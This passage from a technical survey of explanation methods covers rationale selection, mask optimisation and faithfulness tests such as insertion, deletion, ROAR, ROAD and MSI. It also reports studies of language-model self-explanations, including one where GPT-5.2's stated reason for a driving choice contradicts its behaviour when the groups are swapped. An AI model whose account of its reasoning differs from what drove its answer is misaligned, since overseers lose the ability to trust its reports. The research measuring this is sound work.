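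Their generator ignores the label and maximises the length of the vector that the predictor's encoder computes from the rationale, $\|\mathrm{Enc}(Z)\|_2$. The idea comes from work on unfamiliar inputs, which tend to produce short vectors because they don't match the directions a network has learned. On the appearance dataset, this raised the F1 overlap from 66.5% to 72.7%. Adding the cross-entropy back raised it to 75.2%, and the combination was also best on the three other text datasets. So supplementing mutual information worked better than replacing it. A long vector shows only that the encoder responds strongly to the words, whichever label they support.

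Whether diminishing returns are a fault depends on the rationale's purpose. Annotators mark every passage about an aspect, so a rationale that omits the second phrase about the food is scored as incomplete against their marks. A minimal sufficient explanation doesn't need the second phrase, and it is right to stop adding words when the cross-entropy stops falling.

Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, reject overlap with human rationales as an objective measure. If biased training data lead a model to diagnose cancer from the name of the hospital, the name is a good rationale, because a reader who sees it knows not to trust the diagnosis. By this standard, aroma is the right rationale for any predictor that relies on it. In both of their papers, Liu and colleagues instead aim to explain how texts relate to labels, whatever a particular model does. An objective designed to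 suppress spurious words would mislead an auditor who wants to know why one classifier gave its answer.

Dai and Goebel keep the cross-entropy and add a penalty on the squared difference between the number of selected words and a target length. They also train small models to imitate a larger one's word selections and class probabilities. The table gives accuracy on IMDB film reviews for rationales containing about 10% of the tokens.

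| | Full text | Rationale | Rationale, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base (the teacher) | 91.4% | 91.2% | |
| BERT Small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| BERT Mini | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

The two small models do better with a teacher and a tenth of the text than with all of the text and no teacher. Imitating a larger model's probabilities often improves a small classifier even without rationales, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rationales contributed.

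Dai and Goebel measure a rationale's quality by the prediction accuracy it allows at a given length. This measure doesn't depend on human opinion, but they acknowledge that information can leak between the selector and the predictor.

### Language models that name the word

A language model can classify a text and then answer a question about which words led to its decision. The answer looks like a rationale, but the model generates it one token at a time, like any other text. Mask training runs the masked text through the classifier and adjusts the mask to lower a loss on the output. Ordinary language-model training has no such step, so it doesn't ensure that the words the model names are the ones that affected its label, unless someone adds training for this purpose. We can still test the answer as we would test a mask, by removing the named words from the input and running the model again.

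Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, add such training to two versions of Tulu-2, an openly available model with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They build the training set from the model's own behaviour:

1. The model labels a text $x$ with $\hat y$.
2. For each word $w$, they replace the word with a "[REDACTED]" marker and record how far the probability of the label falls, $p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{-w})$.
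3. The word with the largest fall becomes the correct explanation. For "I hate waking up early", it might be "hate".

They use this word to make explanations in three styles. The model names the word (attribution), repeats the sentence with the word blacked out (redaction), or replaces the word with one that should change the label (counterfactual). They then train separate models for each style on about 50,000 examples, mixed with 10,000 from Tulu-2's original training data to limit forgetting.

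An explanation counts as faithful if the edit it describes changes the model's label in a new conversation. After training on explanations, the 7-billion-parameter model's attributions were faithful for 30.0% of tweets in a sentiment task, up from 12.0%, and for 45.7% of SNLI examples, up from 19.9%. Across both models, three tasks and three explanation styles, this training raised 15 of 18 faithfulness scores. Training on correct labels instead mostly didn't help.

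A score of 30.0% is close to the limit. On a sample of 1,000 tweets, the explanations constructed for the 7-billion model passed only 34.2% of the time. With two labels, if there is a single word whose removal changes the answer, removing the word that causes the largest fall also changes it. For about two thirds of these tweets, therefore, no single word could have passed. A tweet with two angry words, for example, keeps its label when either one is removed, although each may be sufficient for that label. Doi and colleagues test only removal. To test sufficiency, we would keep the named word and redact the others.

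Attribution training generalised best. It raised the 13-billion-parameter model's pass rate on tweets from 23.4% to 43.5% when the model could name any number of words, and the improvement held for explanations of equal length. Training on tweets also raised the model's scores by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on news topics. Training on the other two styles transferred poorly to new tasks. Models trained to name a word also became better at redacting and replacing words in tweets, although they had not been trained to do either.

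Doi and colleagues suspected that the models might have learned a fixed habit, such as naming emotional words. They found that the model trained on tweets named words such as "hate" and "can't" in tweets, but "Iraq" and "Google" in news headlines. This rules out a single list of words, but the model could still have learned which words usually matter for a task, without any access to what mattered in its own computation.

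Attribution training also changed the classifier. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, but in their results for news topics, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 59.7% after the training. On the same task, the share of its explanations that passed rose from 18.5% to 28.1%. A less certain classifier changes its label more easily, so part of that rise may not reflect better explanations.

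### Language models that edit the text

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, allow freer edits and add no training. A model labels a text, rewrites it with as few changes as possible to try to change its own label, and then labels the new version. They tested ten models from two families released in 2024, using film reviews and pairs of sentences in which one may follow from the other. The table gives the share of edits that changed the label, averaged over three prompting methods.

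| Model, parameters | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, 1 billion | 4% | 20% |
| LLaMA-3, 3 billion | 46% | 23% |
| LLaMA-3, 8 billion | 90% | 63% |
| LLaMA-3, 70 billion | 89% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 12% | 51% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 26% | 64% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 74% | 84% |
| Qwen-2.5, 14 billion | 80% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5, 32 billion | 89% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5, 72 billion | 87% | 94% |

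Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in model size adds about 12 percentage points to the success rate. But on film reviews, LLaMA-3 gains nothing between 8 and 70 billion parameters, which is more than three doublings, and Qwen-2.5 levels off at 32 billion. Their other estimate is that each doubling roughly doubles the odds of success, which, unlike the first, cannot predict a success rate above 100%.

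Larger models also make more of their edits to words that people had marked as evidence. When the prompt told the model to list the important words first and then change only those, its edits were usually smaller and matched the human marks more closely. But those edits were often less likely to change the label, so an auditor who judged the explanations by their appearance would choose the wrong prompt.

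"Minimal" also has a much weaker meaning for these edits than for a mask. Kalyvas and colleagues measure how much of the text an edit preserves, but they don't check whether a smaller edit would have worked. With the plainest prompt, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3's edits to film reviews changed about 30% of the text on average.

A more basic problem is that a model may not need any self-knowledge to change its own label. Almost any competent classifier, including the model itself, will label a convincing positive review as positive. One control would be to give the edited texts to a different model. If its label changed just as often, the edits would show what makes a review positive in general but little about the model that wrote them. Kalyvas and colleagues don't report this comparison.

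Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a similar control on free-text explanations, which give reasons in sentences and need not name input words. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to answer questions about short descriptions of people, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar case from the same dataset, with and without its explanation. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This is the best evidence so far that a self-explanation can contain information specific to the model that wrote it.

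Model size had a less clear effect here. Explanations improved steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among proprietary models, so the plateau on film reviews may not be specific to that task.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

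## How faithfulness is measured

Mayne and colleagues could check GPT-5.2's account of its driving decision by swapping the men and the women and looking at the new answer. Most tests of masks and saliency maps are similar. Researchers have no list of the pixels a network used, so they change the input according to the explanation and check whether the output responds as expected.

### Insertion and deletion

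*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the two tests that most papers now use. Both need the pixels ranked by importance. *Deletion* starts from the full image and replaces pixels with the fill, the most important first. *Insertion* starts from an image of pure fill and restores the original pixels in the same order. The classifier gives a probability for the class at every step, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. With a good ranking, the probability falls early under deletion, giving a small area, and rises early under insertion, giving a large one.

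An example of the calculation uses the three-feature classifier with $z = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 - 2$, the input $(1,1,1)$, and zeros as the fill values.

| Ranking | Probabilities, insertion | Area | Probabilities, deletion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.12, 0.73, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.745 | 0.98, 0.73, 0.27, 0.12 | 0.517 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.12, 0.27, 0.73, 0.98 | 0.517 | 0.98, 0.95, 0.73, 0.12 | 0.745 |

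*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.228 for the correct ranking and −0.228 for the reversed one.

Petsiuk and colleagues use different fills for the insertion and deletion tests. They insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image because, if an oval piece of a photograph appears on a plain canvas, the classifier may mistake it for a balloon. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant colour because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained. Every method also scored higher on insertion with the blurred canvas, so scores from papers with different fills aren't comparable.

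The fill can also change how methods rank. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion on ResNet50 with eleven fills and more than 15 explanation methods, and the ranking depended heavily on the fill. They prove that this happens even with a linear classifier. Suppose the weights are 3 and 1 and the input is $(0.2, 1)$. Setting the first feature to zero changes the score by 0.6, and setting the second to zero changes it by 1, so the second feature should rank higher. If the fill instead adds the same kind of random noise to either feature, the first changes the score three times as much and should rank higher. Gradient times input gives the best ranking for the zero fill, and the plain gradient does for the noise fill.

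The order under insertion was more stable, but Picard and colleagues attributed this to a flaw in the metric. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, so the score mostly reflects how quickly a ranking brings the image back to something familiar to the classifier. Most of the deletion score comes from images close to the original photograph, which is also why *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion. That paper adds that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones.

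Picard and colleagues propose optimising a fill image for each network until all the activations entering the last layer are zero. This fill removes more information than the usual fills while staying closer to the training data. It still can't be neutral between methods, since in a linear classifier any fixed fill favours the methods that use it as their baseline.

Minimal explanations have a further problem with deletion. Take $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ again, and add a third feature that the classifier ignores. A mask that keeps {1} is a minimal sufficient explanation, but it leaves features 2 and 3 tied. If we break the tie at random, the mask's average deletion area is 0.667. A mask that keeps {1, 2} has a lower, and therefore better, deletion area of 0.5, although it keeps twice as many features. Both masks have an insertion area of 0.833.

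A more direct test of a sufficient set is to keep its pixels, fill in the others and check whether the label stays the same. To compare the set with a saliency map, we can keep the same number of the map's highest-ranked pixels. The result depends on this number, called the budget. Suppose pixel 1 is enough for the label, and so are pixels 2 and 3 together. With a budget of one, the ranking 1, 2, 3 passes and the ranking 2, 3, 1 fails. With a budget of two, both pass, so a large budget hides the differences that matter most for minimality.

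### Removing features and retraining

When accuracy falls after pixels disappear, the cause may be lost evidence or simply a strange image. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, try to separate the two with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image with the average colour.
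3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times, and compare the average with the results for a random ranking and an edge detector.

Lower accuracy means a better map. Retraining greatly raises accuracy. With a random 90% of the pixels removed, a ResNet-50 that hasn't been retrained classifies 0.5% of ImageNet images correctly, while a retrained one reaches 63.53%, compared with 76.68% on full images.

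The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking on three datasets and at every level of removal. Two variants did far better than random. One averages the squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of the image, and the other takes their variance.

ROAR measures how much information about the label remains for a new network, which isn't quite the same as what the original network used. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative for the original model too. That is reasonable, but pixels can also be informative for the original model when removing them doesn't lower the new network's accuracy. If two features carry the same information and we remove one from every image, the new network learns from the other and loses no accuracy. A minimal explanation that keeps only one of the two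 would then look worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy and test several levels of removal to detect it.

The opposite experiment, Keep And Retrain, is closer to a test of sufficiency, but it separated the methods poorly. This isn't surprising, since a random tenth of the pixels is enough for 63.53% accuracy.

### The shape of the hole

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that the retrained network in ROAR can also use the locations of the missing pixels as information. This is another case of label leakage, but here it occurs in the test.

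Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, work out how the leak affects the score. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the pattern of removed pixels and $x'$ the image after the fill. The accuracy of a retrained network depends on the mutual information between $x'$ and $C$, which they split into three parts:

$$I(x';C) = \underbrace{I(C;x' \mid M)}_{\text{kept pixels}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{shape}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid x')}_{\text{correction}} .$$

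The first term is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the removed region, and the third cancels the second to the extent that the filled image hides which region was removed.

In their example, an object appears on the left or right of a picture, and the class is its side. Suppose both sides are equally common, the background is plain grey and a perfect explanation removes exactly the object. The remaining pixels hold no information about the class, so the first term is 0. The position of the hole reveals the class, so the second term is 1 bit, the information in a coin flip. If the fill is black, the hole is visible, so the correction is 0 and the total is 1 bit. The new network is then always right, and the perfect explanation gets the worst possible ROAR score. If the fill is the same grey as the background, the hole is invisible, so the correction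 is 1 bit and the total is 0, as it should be.

The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images.

Leakage also explains why two versions of the test can rank methods differently. It raises accuracy, which lowers a map's score when the most important pixels are removed first but raises it when the least important are removed first. Smoothed Integrated Gradients ranked last of four related methods in the first version and best in the second.

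Their remedy is *noisy linear imputation*, which makes the hole harder to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac16 \,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

The weights add up to 1. If the direct neighbours average 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets 0.5. If some neighbours are also missing, the equations for the missing pixels depend on each other, so a solver finds all the values together. A little random noise then hides that the pixel is an exact average.

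With this fill, the two removal orders ranked eight methods much more similarly, and the rank correlation between them rose from −0.01 to 0.61. Retraining also became almost unnecessary, since the rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. The final test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), therefore skips retraining and takes 33 seconds per method instead of 65 minutes.

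The earlier strong disagreement between the two versions of the test showed that at least one was wrong, but agreement between them doesn't show that either is right. ROAD is probably less reliable for minimal explanations than these correlations suggest, because if 95% of a photograph is missing, the equations spread a few known values over the whole picture. This produces a smooth blur that a network can easily distinguish from a real image.

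### Smooth maps score better

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a second bias that ROAD doesn't remove. They ran ROAR on photographs of 200 bird species, using two rankings that ignore the classifier, one for removing random pixels and one for removing a random rectangle. With half of each image gone, the retrained network was 70.99% accurate when the pixels were random and 28.15% accurate when they formed a rectangle. Scattered gaps leave enough of every part of the bird to recognize it, while a rectangle can remove the whole bird.

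If compact holes lower accuracy more, blurring a map should improve its score. Song and colleagues applied a Gaussian filter to finished maps, and accuracy fell, improving the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. They prove that such a filter cannot add information about the classifier, since its only input is the map. But a filter can still remove noise and make the information in a map easier to use, so the proof is weaker evidence against these measures than the rectangle, which holds no information about the classifier.

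Masks trained with a total variation penalty have the compact shapes that ROAR favours. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM scored slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method, and smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the maps' total variation along with the ROAR score.

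### Data with known evidence

Another kind of test uses data in which the experimenter has decided where the evidence is. We train a classifier on it, explain its decisions and count how much of the planted evidence the explanation finds. Hooker and colleagues built such a dataset to validate ROAR:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0).$$

Each input has 16 features, and $a$ is nonzero for only four of them, so only those four contain the signal $z$. The disturbance $\eta$ affects all 16, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The worst possible ranking puts the twelve uninformative features first. Without retraining, removing features in this order quickly reduced the accuracy of a least-squares classifier, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features had been removed.

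Hooker and colleagues count this as a failure of the test without retraining. But the disturbance is about ten times as strong as the signal, and a least-squares classifier uses the twelve other features to subtract it. Removing those features therefore ruins its predictions, even though they contain no information about $z$. The test without retraining correctly identified the features this classifier relies on, while ROAR correctly identified which features in the data carry information about $z$.

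Planted evidence is therefore a sound standard only if we check that the classifier depends on it. Bhalla and colleagues checked this by moving the noise patches in their chest X-rays, and De Cao and colleagues by working out which digits their counting network had to use. But a planted patch or a row of digits is much simpler than the evidence in a photograph, so a method can pass these tests and still fail on ordinary images.

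### The Minimality–Sufficiency Integration score

The curves ignore the size of a mask, and in May 2026 Singh, Barsky and colleagues, in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026), proposed a score that includes it. It applies to a heatmap with values from 0 to 1 and a threshold $\alpha_{\min}$, above which a pixel counts as part of the explanation:

$$\text{MSI} = \tfrac12\Big[\big(\text{Show}_{>\alpha_{\min}} - \text{Show}_{\le\alpha_{\min}}\big) + \big(A_{\text{show}} - A_{\text{hide}}\big)\Big] - \text{Size}.$$

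$\text{Show}_{>\alpha}$ is the classifier's accuracy when only pixels with values above $\alpha$ remain, and $\text{Show}_{\le\alpha_{\min}}$ is its accuracy on everything outside the explanation. The next two terms are averages over all thresholds from $\alpha_{\min}$ to 1:

$$A_{\text{show}} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha_{\min}} \int_{\alpha_{\min}}^{1} \text{Show}_{>\alpha}\, d\alpha, \qquad A_{\text{hide}} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha_{\min}} \int_{\alpha_{\min}}^{1} \text{Hide}_{>\alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

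$\text{Hide}_{>\alpha}$ removes everything outside the explanation, then the pixels with values above $\alpha$. These averages are insertion and deletion restricted to the explanation. $\text{Size}$ is the share of pixels with values of at least $\alpha_{\min}$.

Singh and colleagues compare two masks for the same noisy picture of a digit.

| | Insertion | Deletion | Score before size | Size | MSI |
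|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused mask | 0.981 | 0.118 | 0.864 | 0.247 | 0.617 |
| Large mask | 0.986 | 0.118 | 0.868 | 0.887 | −0.019 |

On a single image, accuracy can only be 0 or 1. A score of 0.864 before the size penalty is therefore possible only if the classifier predicts the right label from the explanation but not from the rest of the image. This makes the accuracy difference 1, so the averages must contribute 0.728, since $(1+0.728)/2 = 0.864$. The same calculation gives 0.736 for the large mask. Apart from size, the large mask is very slightly better, and the whole difference in the final scores comes from keeping 88.7% of the pixels instead of 24.7%.

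A penalty of 0.01 for each percent of the image the mask covers works well here, but it gives little incentive to shrink masks that are already small, since cutting a mask from 5% to 1% of the image lowers the penalty by only 0.04.

The score also penalises a minimal explanation when another one exists. Suppose either of two patches, each covering 5% of the picture, is enough to produce the right label. An on/off mask of one patch keeps the label, but so does the rest of the image, so the first difference is 0. The averages contribute 1, and the score is $0.5 - 0.05 = 0.45$. A mask of both patches scores $1 - 0.10 = 0.90$. Singh and colleagues intend this, because they want an explanation to cover every relevant region. Their "minimality" therefore means the smallest comprehensive explanation, not the smallest sufficient one.

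### LAX, an adapter trained for the score

Singh and colleagues also train a method, LAX, on an approximation of their score. LAX attaches a small convolutional network to the last feature layer of a frozen classifier. This network outputs a coarse heatmap, which LAX enlarges and multiplies with the image. The masked image goes through the classifier again, and training lowers

$$L = -\log f(m \odot x)_t + \lambda H(P), \qquad P = \mathrm{softmax}(m/\tau),$$

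where $t$ is the correct label, $H$ is the entropy and $\tau$ is a temperature. A low entropy means that a few pixels stand out.

The approximation is loose because the loss doesn't require the classifier to stop assigning the label to the rest of the image, and the entropy doesn't measure the mask's size. Adding the same amount to every value of $m$ leaves the entropy unchanged, so a peak of 1 on a background of 0.4 has the same entropy as a peak of 0.6 on a background of 0. Singh and colleagues monitor the average mask value when they choose $\lambda$.

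The table gives results for ResNet18 on the noisy digits, on bird photographs and on CIFAR-10, with Grad-CAM's value first and LAX's second.

| | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | MSI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.744, 0.917 | 0.250, 0.142 | 0.091, 0.582 |
| Birds | 0.665, 0.767 | 0.412, 0.415 | −0.019, 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.637, 0.739 | 0.384, 0.581 | −0.225, 0.007 |

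LAX wins clearly on the digits, but its lead on the birds depends heavily on how the test removes pixels. The figures above use thresholds on the map's values. When the test removes equal shares of the pixels instead, LAX's lead on insertion shrinks from 0.102 to 0.004.

On CIFAR-10, LAX is much worse on deletion, which Singh and colleagues attribute to images having several informative regions. Its score before the size penalty is also lower than Grad-CAM's, 0.345 against 0.374, so its higher MSI comes entirely from smaller masks. If the classifier is right on 95% of full images and 10% of blank ones, a mask that keeps every pixel has an MSI of $0.85 - 1 = -0.15$, which is higher than that of all five of LAX's competitors, including Grad-CAM. The fixed threshold of 0.4 probably explains part of Grad-CAM's low MSI, because Grad-CAM isn't designed to have a meaningful boundary there.

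### Training for the test

LAX trains for accuracy on masked inputs, which MSI also measures, so evaluating LAX with MSI is circular. The same problem affects every method in this field that optimises the output on a masked input. A mask optimised to preserve the label when the removed parts of the input are set to zero should do well on a sufficiency test that also fills with zeros, and a good result shows mainly that the optimiser worked.

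Methods without training can have the same advantage. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing, which scores a feature by how much the output changes when it is set to zero, should in theory give the best possible result on insertion and deletion. (Redundancy can prevent this. In $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$, zeroing either feature alone has no effect when both equal 1.) That paper counts label changes instead of measuring changes in probability, which weakens the advantage.

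In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) show how far an optimiser can exploit the insertion test. Their method, EQO, optimises each of five nested masks, which keep between 10% and 90% of the image, to raise the predicted class's score, then averages the masks into one ranking. On ResNet50, EQO reached an insertion area of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method they tested, but its maps are fragmented and noisy.

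They then ran the same optimisation on an all-black image, which contains no evidence for any class. ResNet50 ended up predicting 97.1% of the classes they requested. The mask itself had formed a pattern that the network recognised, much as Dabkowski and Gal's barely visible mask made a network stop predicting "cat".

Another of their checks looks inside the network. For each photograph, they switch off channels near the end of the network one at a time, always the one whose loss hurts the predicted class most, until its probability has halved. With those channels off, they repeat the insertion test and compute

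$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion area without the channels}}{\text{insertion area with all channels}} .$$

If the explanation works through the channels that supported the original prediction, $\rho$ should be low. It was between 0.38 and 0.46 for existing methods on ResNet50, but 0.82 for EQO, so most of EQO's insertion score came through other channels. Switching off the same number of random channels had almost no effect for any method.

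Zhang and McMillan's remedy resembles activation matching. During optimisation, they block every gradient that would push an activation further from its value on the full image. The strictest version lowered the insertion area from 0.849 to 0.590 and $\rho$ from 0.82 to 0.42, and the rate of success on black images fell from 97.1% to 0.1%. This result is also relevant to the activation term in Suhail and colleagues' loss, because it suggests that a constraint on activations can prevent masks that fool the network, at least when nothing else does. Smoothness may also be enough, since extremal perturbations had a $\rho$ of 0.41 without any such constraint.

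Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that $\rho$ depends on their choice of layer and that switching off channels can put the network in an unnatural state. On a vision transformer, where they removed image patches instead of channels, the test barely distinguished EQO from two ordinary methods.

### Checks that are harder to satisfy by training

The easiest precaution is to change the fill between training and testing, but the new fill has to be of a different kind. EQO was trained on random solid colours and tested on black, and it still beat the constrained version by 0.26 on ResNet50, about the same gap as when training and test shared a fill. Testing on one plain colour therefore seems to reveal little about an optimiser trained on others. Larger changes have revealed more. For example, Bassan and colleagues' digit explanations withstood small perturbations but usually failed on black.

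Testing an explanation on a second classifier provides an independent check, but it measures whether the explanation transfers, which is slightly different from whether it is faithful to the first classifier. For example, Carter and colleagues' scattered pixels mostly failed on a second ResNet18. This doesn't show that the explanation is unfaithful, because a faithful account of one network's quirks shouldn't work for another. EVAL-X also uses a second network, and is more informative when the selector is suspected of passing the predictor a code.

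Masks trained only for sufficiency do poorly on tests of necessity. EQO had the worst deletion score of all the methods on ResNet50, and LAX did worse than Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10. But a poor result is ambiguous, because a faithful minimal explanation also fails when the image contains a second one. To distinguish the two cases, we could remove the explanation and search the rest of the image for another sufficient set.

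Tests with known evidence are the hardest to pass by accident, because the experimenter decides which evidence is correct before any mask is produced. They have also exposed the clearest failures, such as the explainer that missed the white circle on the sunglasses and the selectors that dropped a switch feature on half of the inputs.

### Do the scores predict usefulness?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to its reader. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to judge whether ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map or an extremal perturbation, and others saw a heatmap of the most eye-catching object, produced by a model that had no access to the classifier's decision. Another group saw the three most similar training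 images from the predicted class. A third of the test photographs contained small adversarial changes that made the network mislabel them.

| Shown with the confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

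On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly in how much they helped people, even though one of them ignored the classifier. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with the optimised masks than with no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a heatmap often covers the dog's body without identifying the feature that distinguishes the breed.

Heatmaps looked more helpful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. Accuracy was then 84.8% with the confidence alone and up to 88.8% with a heatmap.

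For 150 correctly classified photographs from each collection, the study also compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores, all of which measure how well a map overlaps with a box that annotators drew around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case. A map that locates the object well is therefore hardly more useful for this task. The study didn't include insertion, deletion or ROAR, so these correlations don't show whether tests of faithfulness predict usefulness any better.

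An auditor mainly needs a mask to help predict what the classifier will do when the leash or the printed pattern is gone, rather than to help judge whether a label is right. Mayne and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing this kind of prediction, but its readers were language models and its explanations were in prose.

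## Optimised masks and gradient maps on the same tests

An optimised mask and a gradient map are comparable only if both explain the same classifier on the same photographs. Trędowicz and colleagues ran such a comparison in July 2026 to test SEAMS, their method for optimising a mask for each image while the model stays frozen. They compared it with seven maps built from gradients or attention and with two older optimised masks.

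### A mask with a learnable budget

SEAMS gives every pixel a free number $\ell_i$, turns it into a positive value $u_i = \log(1+e^{\ell_i})$, and scales the result:

$$m_i = \min\Big(1,\; \alpha\,\frac{u_i}{\bar u}\Big),$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of all the $u_i$. Before the cut-off at 1, the mask values average exactly $\alpha$, so after it they average at most $\alpha$. This makes $\alpha$ a budget for the whole mask, and the optimiser adjusts it along with the $\ell_i$. Pixels compete for a share. With four pixels, equal values of $u$ and a budget of 0.25, each pixel gets 0.25. Doubling $u$ for the first pixel raises its mask value to 0.4 and lowers the others to 0.2. The competition leaves most values near 0 or 1, without a binarisation penalty or a straight-through estimator.

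The fill has two parts, a heavy blur of the photograph and a distorted copy that SEAMS rotates, swirls, recolours and punches holes in. The model therefore receives a three-part mixture:

$$\tilde x = m \odot x + d \odot x_{\text{dist}} + (1-m-d)\odot x_{\text{blur}}, \qquad d = \min(1-m,\,\alpha).$$

The loss is

$$L = \mathbb E_A\,\big\|g(A(\tilde x)) - g(x)\big\|^2 + 2\alpha .$$

Here $g$ can be any differentiable output of the model, such as a class probability or an internal vector. $A$ is a random moderate change, such as a crop, rotation or colour shift, that the explanation has to withstand. When the target is a class probability, the squared error penalises a rise in confidence as much as a fall, unlike the cross-entropy in Suhail and colleagues' loss.

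The distorted copy should stop the model from using colours and textures that survive the blur. But its share of the fill is also $\alpha$, so it decreases as the mask shrinks. On ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, the budget for preserving the class probability ends at about 1.7%, so a fully removed pixel is then more than 98% blur.

The class probability depends heavily on the blur around the mask. Over ten photographs, it averaged 0.934 with blur around the mask and 0.682 with grey. For a spaniel, it was 0.932 with blur and 0.341 with grey. Trędowicz and colleagues reply that the masks do what they were optimised to do, and that the results with grey show how much they rely on blurred context. That is right, but a person looking at the mask doesn't see this context. Running the model on the blurred photographs alone would show how much of the 0.934 comes from the blur.

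### DAVE and iGOS++

The strongest gradient-based competitor is DAVE, a method for vision transformers. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, write each layer as a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by that input. In one dimension this is $f(x) = a(x)\,x$, and the gradient is

$$f'(x) = a(x) + a'(x)\,x .$$

The first term is the multiplier that the layer applied. The second reflects how fast the multiplier changes with the input, and it can be much larger than the first. If $a(x) = 1 + 0.1\sin(100x)$, the multiplier stays between 0.9 and 1.1, but near $x = 1$ the gradient swings between about −9 and 11. DAVE drops the second term at every layer. It then averages the result over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image and multiplies by the input. The averaging is meant to remove the grid pattern that the transformer's patches leave in gradient maps. The DAVE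 and SEAMS papers share an author, Jacek Tabor, so this comparison is not between rival groups.

iGOS++ optimises a mask with help from Integrated Gradients. Its forerunner I-GOS, from *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019), plays Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game but replaces the ordinary gradient at each step with one integrated along the line to a grey or blurred image. This could help with a classifier such as $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, where a search that starts from the full image has no ordinary gradient to follow but does have an integrated one. As *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes, iGOS++ adds the preservation game to the same loss.

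### Results on ViT-B/16

The table compares the methods on ViT-B/16, a larger transformer, using photographs that it classifies correctly. The widths of the confidence intervals imply about 400 images. The first column tests sufficiency by replacing pixels with the average colour, starting with the least important, which reverses the usual deletion order. The other columns use ROAD's fill, which interpolates between the remaining pixels. All figures are class probabilities in percent, with the standard deviation across images. They are averaged over the curve except in the second column.

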